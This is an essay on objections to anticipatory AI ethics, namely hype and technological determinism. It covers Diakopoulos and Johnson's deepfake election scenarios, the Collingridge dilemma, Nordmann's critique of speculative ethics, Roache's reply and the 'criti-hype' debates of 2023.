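# Objections to Anticipatory AI Ethics: Hype and Technological Determinism

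## Anticipatory ethics and the two objections to it

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify the ethical issues of an emerging technology early enough to influence how people design and use it. Philosophers and social scientists have applied it to nanotechnology, genetics and neurotechnology, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), from the next version of a chatbot to machines that would outdo people at nearly everything. Critics raise two main objections. One is that taking forecasts of powerful AI seriously helps the companies selling it. The other is that such forecasts are based on a mistaken view of how technologies affect societies. The two objections often appear together, but they need different answers.

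*How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* is an example of anticipatory ethics. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, and Deborah Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, published it in Nieman Lab in June 2019, well over a year before the presidential election. It contains seven short fictions about deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. In one, Black voters in Iowa, Michigan and Wisconsin get an email that seems to come from their local Democratic Party. An embedded deepfake shows the Rev. Al Sharpton greeting each voter by name, warning of false information about polling places and urging them to use the address in the email. The address is wrong, and on election day polling staff turn some of these voters away.

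The deepfake in this scenario harms voters, who lose the chance to vote, and Sharpton, whose face and voice somebody used without asking. It doesn't attack a candidate, so it differs from the standard worry that one candidate will smear another. Diakopoulos and Johnson found cases like this by varying who makes the fake, why, in what medium, at what point in the campaign and through which channel. A fake that appears three days before the vote leaves little time for a rebuttal, and one that circulates in closed Facebook groups may never get one. Their longer academic version, *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes* (2019), has eight scenarios. It separates harms to voters, harms to candidates and threats to the integrity of the election, and discusses four remedies: media literacy, defence of the people depicted, verification, and moderation of what gets publicity.

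The deepfake scenarios had to be plausible, which Nieman Lab explains as "what you might reasonably believe could happen", but nobody claimed that the Sharpton email would arrive or gave odds on it. The reader's task was to think of ways to make the scenarios less probable. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of scenario. Predictive scenarios forecast what is going to happen, explorative ones set out what might happen, and normative ones work out how to get to a chosen goal. The deepfake scenarios are explorative. Work of this kind is hard to mark right or wrong afterwards, because if nobody ever sends the email, the scenario may have been silly or the warning may have worked.

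Ethicists have an easier start with a technology already in use, because they can begin with what has gone wrong. Philip Brey (2012) observes in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that many of the internet's ethical issues came to light because users ran into them. A technology still in the laboratory has no users yet, so the ethicist has to imagine the devices, the people who will use them and the problems they will have.

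### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument against waiting for complaints comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. Both conditions are rarely met at once. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know what needs changing. Later they know, but other technologies have come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

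His example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that runs out. Those problems are now well known, but change is very hard. With AI, the period when change is easy may be short. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that the faster systems that produce text and images change, the more likely it is that people will depend on them before anyone has examined them properly.

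People do sometimes make use of the early period. Long before self-driving cars were common, philosophers and others began arguing about how such a car should behave in an unavoidable accident. According to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), the debate led to specific policy recommendations, some of which have informed legislation.

Collingridge himself concluded from the dilemma that early prediction is hopeless, which those who cite it in support of anticipation do not always mention. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, and to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on just one. He seems to be advising people to prepare to correct mistakes instead of trying to forecast them.

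Croy replies that following this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge gave up on. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a car maker in 1908 could not have judged how much correctability was worth buying. Nobody yet had the means or any reason to monitor air pollution, so the car maker could not have estimated what monitoring would cost. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, adds that flexible design will not prevent some harms. A large quantum computer could undermine today's security protocols because of its capabilities, however adaptable its makers try to keep it.

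Croy's reply seems right, and it supports anticipatory ethics better than the dilemma alone does. Foresight comes in degrees. Croy notes that people in 1990 could not predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but they could predict far more than people in 1908 could about the car. Anticipatory ethics only needs people to see far enough ahead, at least some of the time, to act on what they see.

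### What Johnson and Brey ask of the ethicist

In 2011, eight years before the deepfake scenarios, Johnson set out her version of the practice in a study of "software agents", programs that make financial decisions, control transport or carry out military tasks with seemingly little human control. She asked who would be accountable when one went wrong. In her method, the ethicist studies a system while engineers are still making it, reasons about how the law is likely to handle accountability, and uses that reasoning to influence the design. She also distrusted the word "autonomous" for such programs, because the way people classify a thing has real effects, and she thought this label invited moral and legal trouble. She made only modest claims for her forecasts, holding that anticipatory thinking could shape the design of computer systems even if it turned out to be wrong. This standard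 requires much less accuracy, but wrong thinking can also make a design worse.

Brey's method, anticipatory technology ethics, is more of a procedure. The ethicist first divides the subject into levels. Nuclear technology, for instance, is a collection of techniques; a reactor or a bomb is an artifact made with them; and an application is a particular use of an artifact in a particular setting. Some issues arise at the level of the technology. Nuclear energy, for example, produces radioactive waste whatever the design of the reactor. Other issues appear only when the ethicist specifies who is using the artifact and for what.

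Brey says the ethicist should consult engineers about the techniques themselves. Artifacts and applications require forecasts, for which she should first look at existing studies, then consult experts, including historians, sociologists and people from marketing, and carry out her own futures study if that is still not enough. She can even take ideas from science fiction, provided somebody then checks whether they are feasible.

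The ethical analysis then has two stages. In the identification stage, the ethicist compares the forecast devices with a checklist of values covering harms, rights, fair distribution and the common good. To do this, she turns each value into a condition she can look for in the world. For example, she treats information privacy as people's ability to control access to information about themselves, and asks whether the future system would leave them that ability. In the evaluation stage, she asks how serious each issue is, how likely it is to matter in society and which other values it conflicts with. Designers and policymakers can then act on the results.

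Anticipatory ethics relies on forecasting much more than the deepfake stories do. Ideally, Brey thought, forecasters would systematically predict which devices and uses are possible and when they might appear. He warned ethicists against getting lost in idle speculation. He also described a safer approach, discussing only the features that nearly any version of the technology will have, but he thought it would miss too many issues.

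Later users of the method have made it less predictive. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) applied it to climate engineering, neurotechnology and digital extended reality for TechEthos, an EU-funded research project. They wanted ethicists to consult both the public and experts, consider different time horizons, and look at benefits as well as harms. They also prioritized uncertainty over likelihood, which brings the method closer to exploring what could happen.

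### Hype, determinism and the objections

The dispute is sharpest over transformative AI, meaning AI that would cause rapid, radical change in nearly every sector of society. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends anticipatory ethics against both objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He adds to the definition that such AI would have unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail now. That would make transformative AI about the hardest subject an anticipatory ethicist could choose.

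Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or support to it. This definition excludes well-supported claims that bring in investors and wild claims that everybody ignores.

Technological determinism has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, it covers any talk of technology as a force that acts on society from outside. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, an article from Technology and Society, attributes this way of talking about AI to nearly every influential American who discusses the subject, although specialists mostly hold that societies shape their technologies. The strict sense, which is at issue here, is the view that one can predict a technology's overall social outcomes from its internal properties alone. Someone who predicts the collapse of elections just from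 the realism of deepfakes is a determinist in this sense, unlike someone who also considers the timing of the campaign, the channel and the voters who never see the correction.

According to the moral objection, ethicists who study the effects of powerful AI have to suppose that it is coming, or at least that it may be. They therefore publicly agree with the companies that profit most from that belief, which lends credence to those companies' marketing. Critics often add that worrying about future systems draws attention away from the harms of present ones.

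The epistemic objection is that forecasters infer what AI will do to society from what the technology can do, and leave out the institutions it will enter and the unexpected uses people will find for it. On this view, ethical conclusions that depend on such forecasts have no sound basis. Alfred Nordmann made a forerunner of this objection in 2007, before the present AI boom, against "speculative" ethics, which treats remote technical possibilities as if they were on their way.

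Either objection can apply without the other. Suppose an ethicist takes proper account of labour law and accounting practice and correctly concludes that software agents will take over most bookkeeping within five years. A company that sells such agents then cites her paper in its pitch to investors, alongside a claim that its product will soon run whole firms. She has made no determinist inference, but the moral objection still applies to her because her reputation lends credibility to a claim she never made. Now suppose a man infers that democracy will soon end because machines can write persuasive text, and he records this only in a private notebook. He has helped no seller, but his inference is bad, and it would still be bad if democracy did soon end for some other reason.

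Hype and determinism can still occur together. A forecast that omits conditions about institutions is shorter and more dramatic than one that includes them, and probably easier to use in an advertisement. But correcting one fault does not correct the other. An ethicist who removes the determinism from her arguments may still help companies sell AI, and if she stops publishing to avoid helping them, her reasoning is no better. The two objections also require different evidence. Whether warnings about AI help the people who sell it depends on how readers, investors and lawmakers respond, which researchers can study by experiment, while judging whether a forecast is determinist requires reading the argument for it.

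People also confuse both objections with the claim that powerful AI is impossible or a long way off. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a similar claim, that we should expect neither salvation by a powerful, good AI nor extinction by an uncontrollable one. A few lines earlier, it includes the complaint that discussions of ethics sometimes act as a smokescreen for harmful business, which is much closer to the moral objection. The claim about salvation and extinction is a forecast that events could refute, while the complaint about ethics could remain true however far the technology advances. A critic who expects transformative AI next year can consistently hold that ethicists are advertising for its makers and that nobody can predict its effects on society from its design. Someone who expects no such AI this century may see no harm in ethicists thinking about it.

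## The original critique: speculative ethics and nanotechnology

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Its promoters promised new materials and better diagnostic tests. The boldest also promised mind-reading interfaces, molecular factories that would make everyone rich, and an end to ageing. Ethicists had begun to debate who should have access to these things. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought this debate did harm whichever side people took.

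He objected to ethical work on technologies that would remove the body's limits, for example by giving people new senses or unlimited lifespans. In 2007 these technologies needed breakthroughs that seemed theoretically possible at best. He did not object to ethicists studying glasses, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, which already exist and produce what he called enhancement effects on bodies that remain as limited as before.

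### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann begins with a kind of "if-then" sentence. The "if" clause introduces a technology that might come about, and the "then" clause gives a consequence that people must deal with now. By the second clause, the writer is treating the technology as on its way rather than as a possibility. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

His clearest example is immortality. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality from someone amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version of this conditional, anyone who doubts that medical research will deliver immortality reasonably soon is an accomplice to murder.

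In the short version, someone can be guilty of withholding a cure that may not exist. It also assumes that withholding a cure would be murder, which the original, true conditional left open. The original concerned someone who keeps a working treatment from the dying, but the short version condemns someone who merely doubts that researchers will find one. Everybody then has a duty to support the research, however remote its chance of success.

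The nearest real case Nordmann cites is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. De Grey's remark accuses nobody of murder, so the full argument is partly a construction. The milder cases are closer to what people were actually saying. Some argued that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, societies need to prepare for global abundance and reorganize their economies. The futurologist Ian Pearson and others argued that if machines act more and more independently, legislators need to adjust criminal codes to hold machines responsible. In both arguments, a technology that people do not have becomes a reason to act today.

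Extrapolating a trend can have the same effect. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades partly because the computer industry used it as a roadmap. Enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil then drew similar curves for technology as a whole. Someone who believes in such a curve can mistake a small advance for the start of a huge one. Participants in a 2006 workshop did this when they projected that brain–computer interfaces might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Readers then take "if present trends continue" as a promise and forget to ask whether the trends will continue.

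A writer can do all this while sincerely rejecting technological determinism. Nordmann's example is James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, who hoped for a democratic debate about human enhancement and wanted society to have more influence on technology. Yet Wilsdon wrote in the Financial Times that enhancement technologies were starting to leave "the pages of science fiction" for the laboratory, and would later be on sale. He went from fiction to sale in half a sentence, without mentioning that anyone would have to fund the technologies, approve them or want to buy them. In a book they edited, Wilsdon and a colleague raised the question of hype, but then made three practical suggestions that all took ever more radical enhancement for granted. Nordmann says they should have started by suggesting that somebody find out what new capabilities people might actually face.

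It is harsh to judge Wilsdon on half a sentence in a newspaper, and Nordmann concedes that newspapers demand strong claims. But his remark suggests a useful way to check whether an author who disavows determinism is still a determinist in practice, which is to ask whether anyone in the forecast could have said no. Wilsdon does not seem to have resented the criticism. In *From foresight to hindsight*, a response to a later essay by Nordmann, he supported the view that history has a lot to offer science and technology policy.

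### The burden of proof

People who want the public to act on a threat usually have to produce evidence that it is real. Nordmann thinks speculative ethicists reverse this burden, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He said that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years.

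Nordmann reads Bostrom as inferring from a lack of certainty that both possibilities are equally probable. On this reasoning, if we can't be sure that something is impossible, we have reason enough to take it seriously. Nordmann compares this to creationists' argument that, because evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof, creationism deserves equal standing as another unproven theory.

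Nordmann is right that ignorance isn't evidence, and the passage he quotes from Bostrom contains no evidence that human-level AI was coming. But his criticism of Bostrom is only partly right, because Bostrom concluded just that people should consider the possibility. That conclusion holds if the stakes are high and the probability is more than negligible, even if it is far below a half. A government that plans its schools and pensions up to 2050 on the assumption that no such AI will arrive is also relying on a forecast, and someone could reasonably ask what evidence supports it. Human-level AI by 2050 also looks much less incredible in 2026 than it did in 2007, which weakens Nordmann's example.

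Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord shifted the burden of proof in a more sophisticated way, with a test for status quo bias. Many people who would refuse to have their intelligence raised would also refuse to have it lowered. Bostrom and Ord argue that these people seem to believe human intelligence is at exactly the right level, and that if they cannot defend that belief, they are probably just attached to how things are. Nordmann objects that people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future now have to prove that they are not irrational. He makes the same criticism of opponents of enhancement who accept this burden and write long rebuttals, since they too treat the technology as something everyone must already have an answer to.

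Global warming is his model of how to do it properly. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science. Then they looked for ways to slow or stop it. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades" is also a conditional about an alarming future. He says people used it to ask whether the trends would continue and what could prevent that, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

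That last remark exaggerates the difference, because people do prepare for the rising seas they hope to avoid, for example by raising dykes. The contrast is more useful as a point about evidence. Climate scientists have a physical model that explains why burning coal raises temperatures, whereas Kurzweil's curves show growth without explaining why it should continue. The contrast therefore does not discredit all forecasts about new technology, since a forecaster who can explain what drives a trend, and what would stop it, has done some of what Nordmann admires in the climate case.

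### Asking what a promise demands now

Nordmann wants ethicists to stop asking what the future will bring, because he thinks the question leaves them only bad options. They can measure the future against a fixed human nature, which is historically implausible, or against present customs, even though asking the question presupposes that those customs will be gone. They can also tell future people what is good for them, or refrain from judging at all.

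Ethicists should ask instead, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" An ethicist can answer this using what she knows today. She treats the promise as a claim on today's money, laws and attention, and asks how credible it is and whether it would solve a problem that people acknowledge having. She can also ask what the promise implies is wrong with how people live now. For example, biomedical researchers may think of human cells as little factories with repairable machinery. According to Nordmann, that research already challenges how people understand themselves, whether or not anybody ever repairs a cell, so critics can discuss it without forecasting anything.

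This proposal covers more of AI ethics than its author may have expected. He allows that some extrapolations are reasonable, and says one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underpins currently funded research. Several companies raise money expressly to build AI that outperforms people at most work, so by this test ethicists may examine that vision and ask why anyone should accept it.

But they probably cannot answer without a forecast. A patient deciding whether to join a drug trial wants to know what the drug will do to her, as well as whether she has the disease and how credible the researchers are. Similarly, someone deciding whether to accept a promise of powerful AI needs some idea of what would happen if the companies kept it.

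### Scarce attention and borrowed credibility

Nordmann wrote that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that ethicists should not waste it on incredible futures. This is an argument from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time, money or attention. His main example of a neglected alternative is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to relieve tremors or severe depression. The current can also alter a patient's mood. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, patients were already depending on a device in a new way, resuming nearly normal lives when it was switched on.

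He developed the argument with Arie Rip, a scholar of science policy at the University of Twente. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) recall that in 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers. By then, they thought, the ethicists had run too far ahead and were neglecting what scientists were actually doing. For instance, few nanoethicists had taken an interest in new sensors that were likely to let hospitals monitor patients remotely, which would transform relations between doctors and patients. Nordmann and Rip don't count papers by subject, so this is their impression as well-placed insiders.

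Nordmann and Rip also explain why speculation was so common. Institutions funded ethics research to build trust and anticipate objections, and philosophers like dramatic cases. The promoters of nanotechnology benefited too. Nordmann and Rip write that researchers who discuss the ethics of nanotechnology "lend further credibility to its power and promise", and that the most visionary promoters are therefore the first to call for ethical consideration. A reader who sees professors arguing over who should control mind-reading machines may well conclude that such machines are coming, even if the professors disapprove of them. In 2007 Nordmann had already called such debates "future friendly" even when the participants reject the predicted future with moral outrage.

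This is an early form of the moral objection to anticipatory AI ethics, and it applies to warnings as much as to praise. But according to the same commentary, worries about the most futuristic visions can cast a shadow over all ongoing work in nanoscience. If so, alarming ethics might lose promoters support as well as win it.

Nordmann and Rip recommend more discussion of the quality of promises, which at the time hardly anyone had an incentive to check. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a meeting on human enhancement, reports more specific requests from Nordmann. He wanted historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth, and an academy of science to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. He also wanted scientists with the courage to distinguish in public between what is physically possible and what engineers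 can do. All of this is work on the future, which he seems to have wanted someone to do before the ethicists began.

### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already answered the 2007 paper in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008). She argues that if ethicists avoid every scenario that seems too speculative, scientists will go on working without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics will be off limits. She calls the issue of speculation "a red herring". In her view, ethicists and scientists should concentrate on what is most valuable, and whether an issue is current or likely matters less.

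She also objects to a version of the precautionary principle that counts only "credible" threats. She points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it would be severe enough. People are also unreliable judges of likelihood, because their estimates vary with how much they want an outcome and whether the activity that might cause it is familiar and under their control. An ethicist who studies only what seems likely will be guided partly by these biases.

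Opportunity cost can still give a different answer from expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ethicist has one year for research. She could study a mind-reading device that has a 1% chance of ever existing and would harm 100,000 people if it did, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 people. Nobody knows much about the device, so her work would protect only 2% of the victims, or 2,000 people, if the device existed. On average she would spare 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 people, so the project, considered by itself, is worth a year.

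She could also study an implant that surgeons already use and that will certainly harm 500 people. Because she can talk to the patients and examine the device, a year's work would protect a fifth of them, or 100 people. If she chose the mind-reading project instead, she would give up protecting those 100 people, five times as many as that project would protect, even though the expected harm from mind reading is twice as large.

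Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If the mind-reading device has more than a 5% chance of existing, studying it spares more than 100 people on average and is the better choice. Studying it is also better at a 1% chance if several colleagues are already working on the implant and one more researcher would protect only ten extra patients. Opportunity cost is therefore a reason for ethicists to divide their attention carefully, but it can't support a general rule against remote cases because it can favour either kind of case. Roache could accept this, since someone who wants to maximize value has to count what she gives up.

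To reject the remote case in principle, Nordmann needs a reason not to multiply an event's probability by its impact at all, as people who assess risk do. He gives one in a note to *(Im)Plausibility2*, a later paper, where he denies that an enormous impact can make an implausible event worth discussing. He says it is possible that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, will create a black hole that destroys the Earth, but that the proposition is still "simply implausible" and has not proven worthy of sustained discussion.

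CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, asked physicists to review this danger before switching the machine on, and they found none. The review took very little effort compared with what was at stake, and it was the kind of reality check that Nordmann had asked for elsewhere. He is still right that such calculations are easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a catastrophe so large that it outweighs every present problem at any probability above zero. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* calls the usual defence of speculative ethics a "mere possibility" argument, and holds that one can defeat such arguments by combining science with an analysis of the reasoning. That seems better than refusing to examine them. With a quick check, people can find out whether a small probability has any basis and then decide how much more time it deserves.

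### Thought experiments and drills

Roache counted thought experiments as a form of speculative ethics, so an attack on speculation would threaten them too. Nordmann had tried to exempt them from the start. He wrote in 2007 that philosophers take Descartes's deceiving demon seriously enough to learn from it, but not seriously enough to believe in it. He was also happy for people to ask themselves whether they would choose their own body and mind if they could choose any. They might learn what they value without having to believe that they will ever face the choice.

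He answered her directly in a 2014 discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. People who conduct thought experiments know that their premises are counterfactual. His critique concerns people who take up a futuristic "what if" to prepare for its effects, and so blur the line between the imagined and the expected. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly proposes that the more one has to speculate about a technology's features, the more one should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations.

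This answer saves the thought experiments but leaves Roache's point about severe outcomes unanswered. It also condemns too much, because people can prepare for something while still treating it as hypothetical. Office workers in a fire drill, for example, act on a "what if" without thinking the building is burning. Speculation also has benefits besides preparation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, argues that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unvoiced and notice values they might have ignored.

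### Trivial and non-trivial futures

In the same 2014 paper, Nordmann answers the fire drill example by distinguishing two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, the future is a later moment in the world as we know it. Pilots can rehearse engine failure in a thunderstorm, and learner drivers can expect a child to run after a ball, because versions of these events have happened before. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different world, separated from ours by some new capability. He thinks people can prepare for surprises in the known world but cannot anticipate a non-trivial future, because nobody can know how society will have changed by then.

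The "trivial" future extends what is already happening, however important it may be. It includes rising sea levels, while mind reading belongs to the non-trivial future because it depends on a series of breakthroughs. He says that looking too hard for the non-trivial can also make people overlook developments already under way. Fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock, was an old idea, but it surprised experts who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

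Transformative AI is far from trivial by this standard, but the distinction is hard to apply. Nordmann considers it trivial to state that the oceans will have risen by a certain number of metres by 2025, but not that climate change will have become catastrophic by then. Yet a large enough rise would surely be catastrophic. Forecasts about AI have the same difficulty. A program that takes over most bookkeeping extends what software already does, and one that takes over most jobs might do so through many small extensions, with no clear point at which the known world ends.

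He also accuses people who judge a non-trivial future of paternalism. By the time a new technology is part of everyday life, the people who use it will have changed along with it, and will judge it by values we do not share and cannot imagine having. If we judge it for them by our values, we are deciding what is good for people we don't understand. In 2007 he had made the related claim that, strictly speaking, we cannot imagine ourselves as other than we are. Roache doubted that this was a problem.

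The charge of paternalism has some force against a critic who finds implanted memory aids repulsive, because people who grow up with the aids may be glad to have them. It has very little force against someone who wants to prevent an accident that would kill those people. Engineers who bury nuclear waste know almost nothing about the values of people ten thousand years from now, but they are hardly paternalistic in assuming that those people would rather not be poisoned. Much of the concern about powerful AI is about harms like these.

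His most technical argument is in *(Im)Plausibility2*, where the "2" stands for "squared". He ranks kinds of possibility from least to most demanding. A hydrogen economy is technically possible but isn't feasible as long as making hydrogen takes more energy than people get out of it. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but it is not plausible that they will carry today's commuters. Assessing a claim about an event in a future world requires judging both how plausible it is that this world will succeed ours and how plausible the event is within it. For example, in a world of mind readers, it is quite plausible that the police would arrest people before they committed their crimes, but the world itself is implausible. A climate catastrophe is plausible, but even in that world, giant mirrors between the Earth and the sun are not.

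Nordmann sees no accepted way to combine the two judgements, and he advises people to avoid such claims or state their assumptions openly. For probabilities, the standard rule is to multiply the probability of the world by the probability of the event given that world. The rule doesn't supply these numbers, which may be little better than guesses, but it shows why a detailed story about the far future deserves less confidence than its separate steps seem to. This is more a reason to keep forecasts modest than to stop making them.

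Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly, as if it always meant prediction. Many people construct scenarios to show how many ways things could go, and do not need any of them to come true. The deepfake stories of Diakopoulos and Johnson are an example. Nordmann himself recommends imagining alternative worlds, provided that people treat them as proposals and do not call them possible futures. Urueña counts this as anticipation under another name. The name would still matter to Nordmann, because people tend to prepare for something presented as a future, even though they could reject it if it were presented as a proposal. Grunwald has developed his own way of examining the assumptions about the future on which speculative ethics depends.

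### What remains if the technology is likely

Much of the 2007 critique depends on the word "incredible". If good evidence accumulates that a forecast technology is coming, as it has for at least some forms of powerful AI, ethicists who study it are no longer wasting their attention on a fantasy. Opportunity cost still applies, but it may now count in their favour, as it did in the invented example once the chance of a mind-reading device passed 5%. The forecasters have also met their burden of proof that the technology will arrive, but they still need evidence for every further claim, such as that it will empty the offices or end democracy.

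The complaint about foreshortening still partly applies when a forecast is likely. A writer who drops the "if" from such a forecast does not mislead her readers much about whether the technology will come, but she can still lead them to think it is inevitable. Urueña notes that people can treat an imagined future as a settled fact even when they have good grounds for finding it plausible. A technology may be likely only because nobody with the power to stop it has tried, and readers who hear that it is inevitable are less inclined to try.

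The paternalism charge never depended on probability, so its strength is unchanged. Of the two doubts in plausibility squared, the one about whether the future world will arrive mostly disappears, but the one about what will happen in it remains. A forecaster can be right that capable software agents are coming and wrong about who will lose work, because that also depends on employers, courts and unions.

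Nordmann and Rip's point about credibility changes more when the technology is likely. An ethicist who treats a likely technology as likely lends credibility to a true claim, which is not wrong in itself, though a company may still use her name to support its other claims.

Nordmann asks why anyone should accept the promise now. This question becomes more urgent when the technology becomes likely, because people can no longer leave it unanswered and trust that the engineers will fail.

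## The charge that AI forecasts amplify hype

Nordmann and Rip thought nanoethicists lent credibility to the promoters of nanotechnology, who welcomed their involvement. Critics of AI ethics say much the same about AI ethicists, and they have another reason for suspicion, because many of the most alarming warnings about AI come from the companies that build it.

The charge can hold even if nobody lies. In the earlier example, an ethicist's careful paper on bookkeeping ended up in a company's pitch to investors. She exaggerated nothing, but investors who discount advertisements may believe her because she has nothing to sell. If the pitch works, the company raises more money and builds faster, which may speed up the changes she forecast. Writing the paper also left her less time for people whom existing software wrongly turns down for jobs or benefits.

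Good intentions don't rebut the charge that AI forecasts amplify hype. But the charge depends on several claims about how other people react to warnings, and any of them could be false.

### Criti-hype and wishful worries

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the charge its best-known name in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In the central passage, which Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel writes that entrepreneurs and their publicists say AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering or blockchain will soon transform society. The critics he has in mind accept that prediction but replace the benefits with dangers, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

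Vinsel extended the charge to academics. He wrote that since at least the 1990s, researchers have won grants to study the social and moral side of one emerging technology after another, and that many of them, though certainly not all, repeated or even amplified the promoters' most dramatic claims.

Belshaw came to the essay through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors, meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds has accepted that claim, and an advertiser who reads the warning may well decide to spend more with Meta. A more skeptical critic would ask whether the advertisements work as well as Meta says, and might object that Meta collects a great deal of personal data for very little result. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You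 to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied his word to scenarios in which AI fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips.

Criti-hype can also concern products that are already on sale. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems meant to do tasks that no software could ever perform, such as reading a criminal character from a face. He includes emotion recognition because it assumes a uniform link between facial expressions and inner feelings that psychologists have repeatedly failed to find. A campaigner who warns that emotion-reading cameras will expose everybody's private feelings implies that the cameras work. Sharma advises campaigners to begin by saying that they don't. So people who worry about present harms, who are usually the ones accusing others of criti-hype, can produce it too.

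The historian of technology David Brock had described something similar in 2019, which he called "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have". Examples include how people will fight boredom when they live dramatically longer, and how they can protect their privacy once technology makes them telepathic. He contrasted these with "actual agonies" such as collapsing ecosystems, growing inequality and the rise of fascist movements.

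The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement* and gave older examples. In 1993 the psychiatrist Peter Kramer wrote that Prozac could make people "better than well", and feared that people who were always happy might not be fully human. Horgan guesses that many readers ignored the philosophical questions and asked for the drug. Prozac became one of the best-selling drugs in history, though according to Horgan it works no better than older antidepressants, which barely beat placebos. In 2003 President George W. Bush's bioethics council wondered whether somebody who downloaded a physics textbook into a brain chip would really know physics, although nobody had any idea how to do this.

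Worrying that Prozac would make people happy all the time also advertised the drug, since many people would accept that drawback. Brock's phrase fits AI less well, because mass boredom in a world without work may be a problem that it would be nice to have, but human extinction is not. Horgan nevertheless suspects that Elon Musk talks about the threat of superintelligent machines to market his own investments in AI. This would work only if listeners took the danger as a sign of how powerful the product is, which is different from wanting the danger itself.

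### The critics of 2023

The charge reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March, Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Within days, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, published a reply with the linguist Emily Bender and two others who had worked with them on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They also thought the letter did not address the harm companies were already doing to workers and to the people whose data they took.

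In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, began to warn about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pay attention to today's problems. Later that month, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

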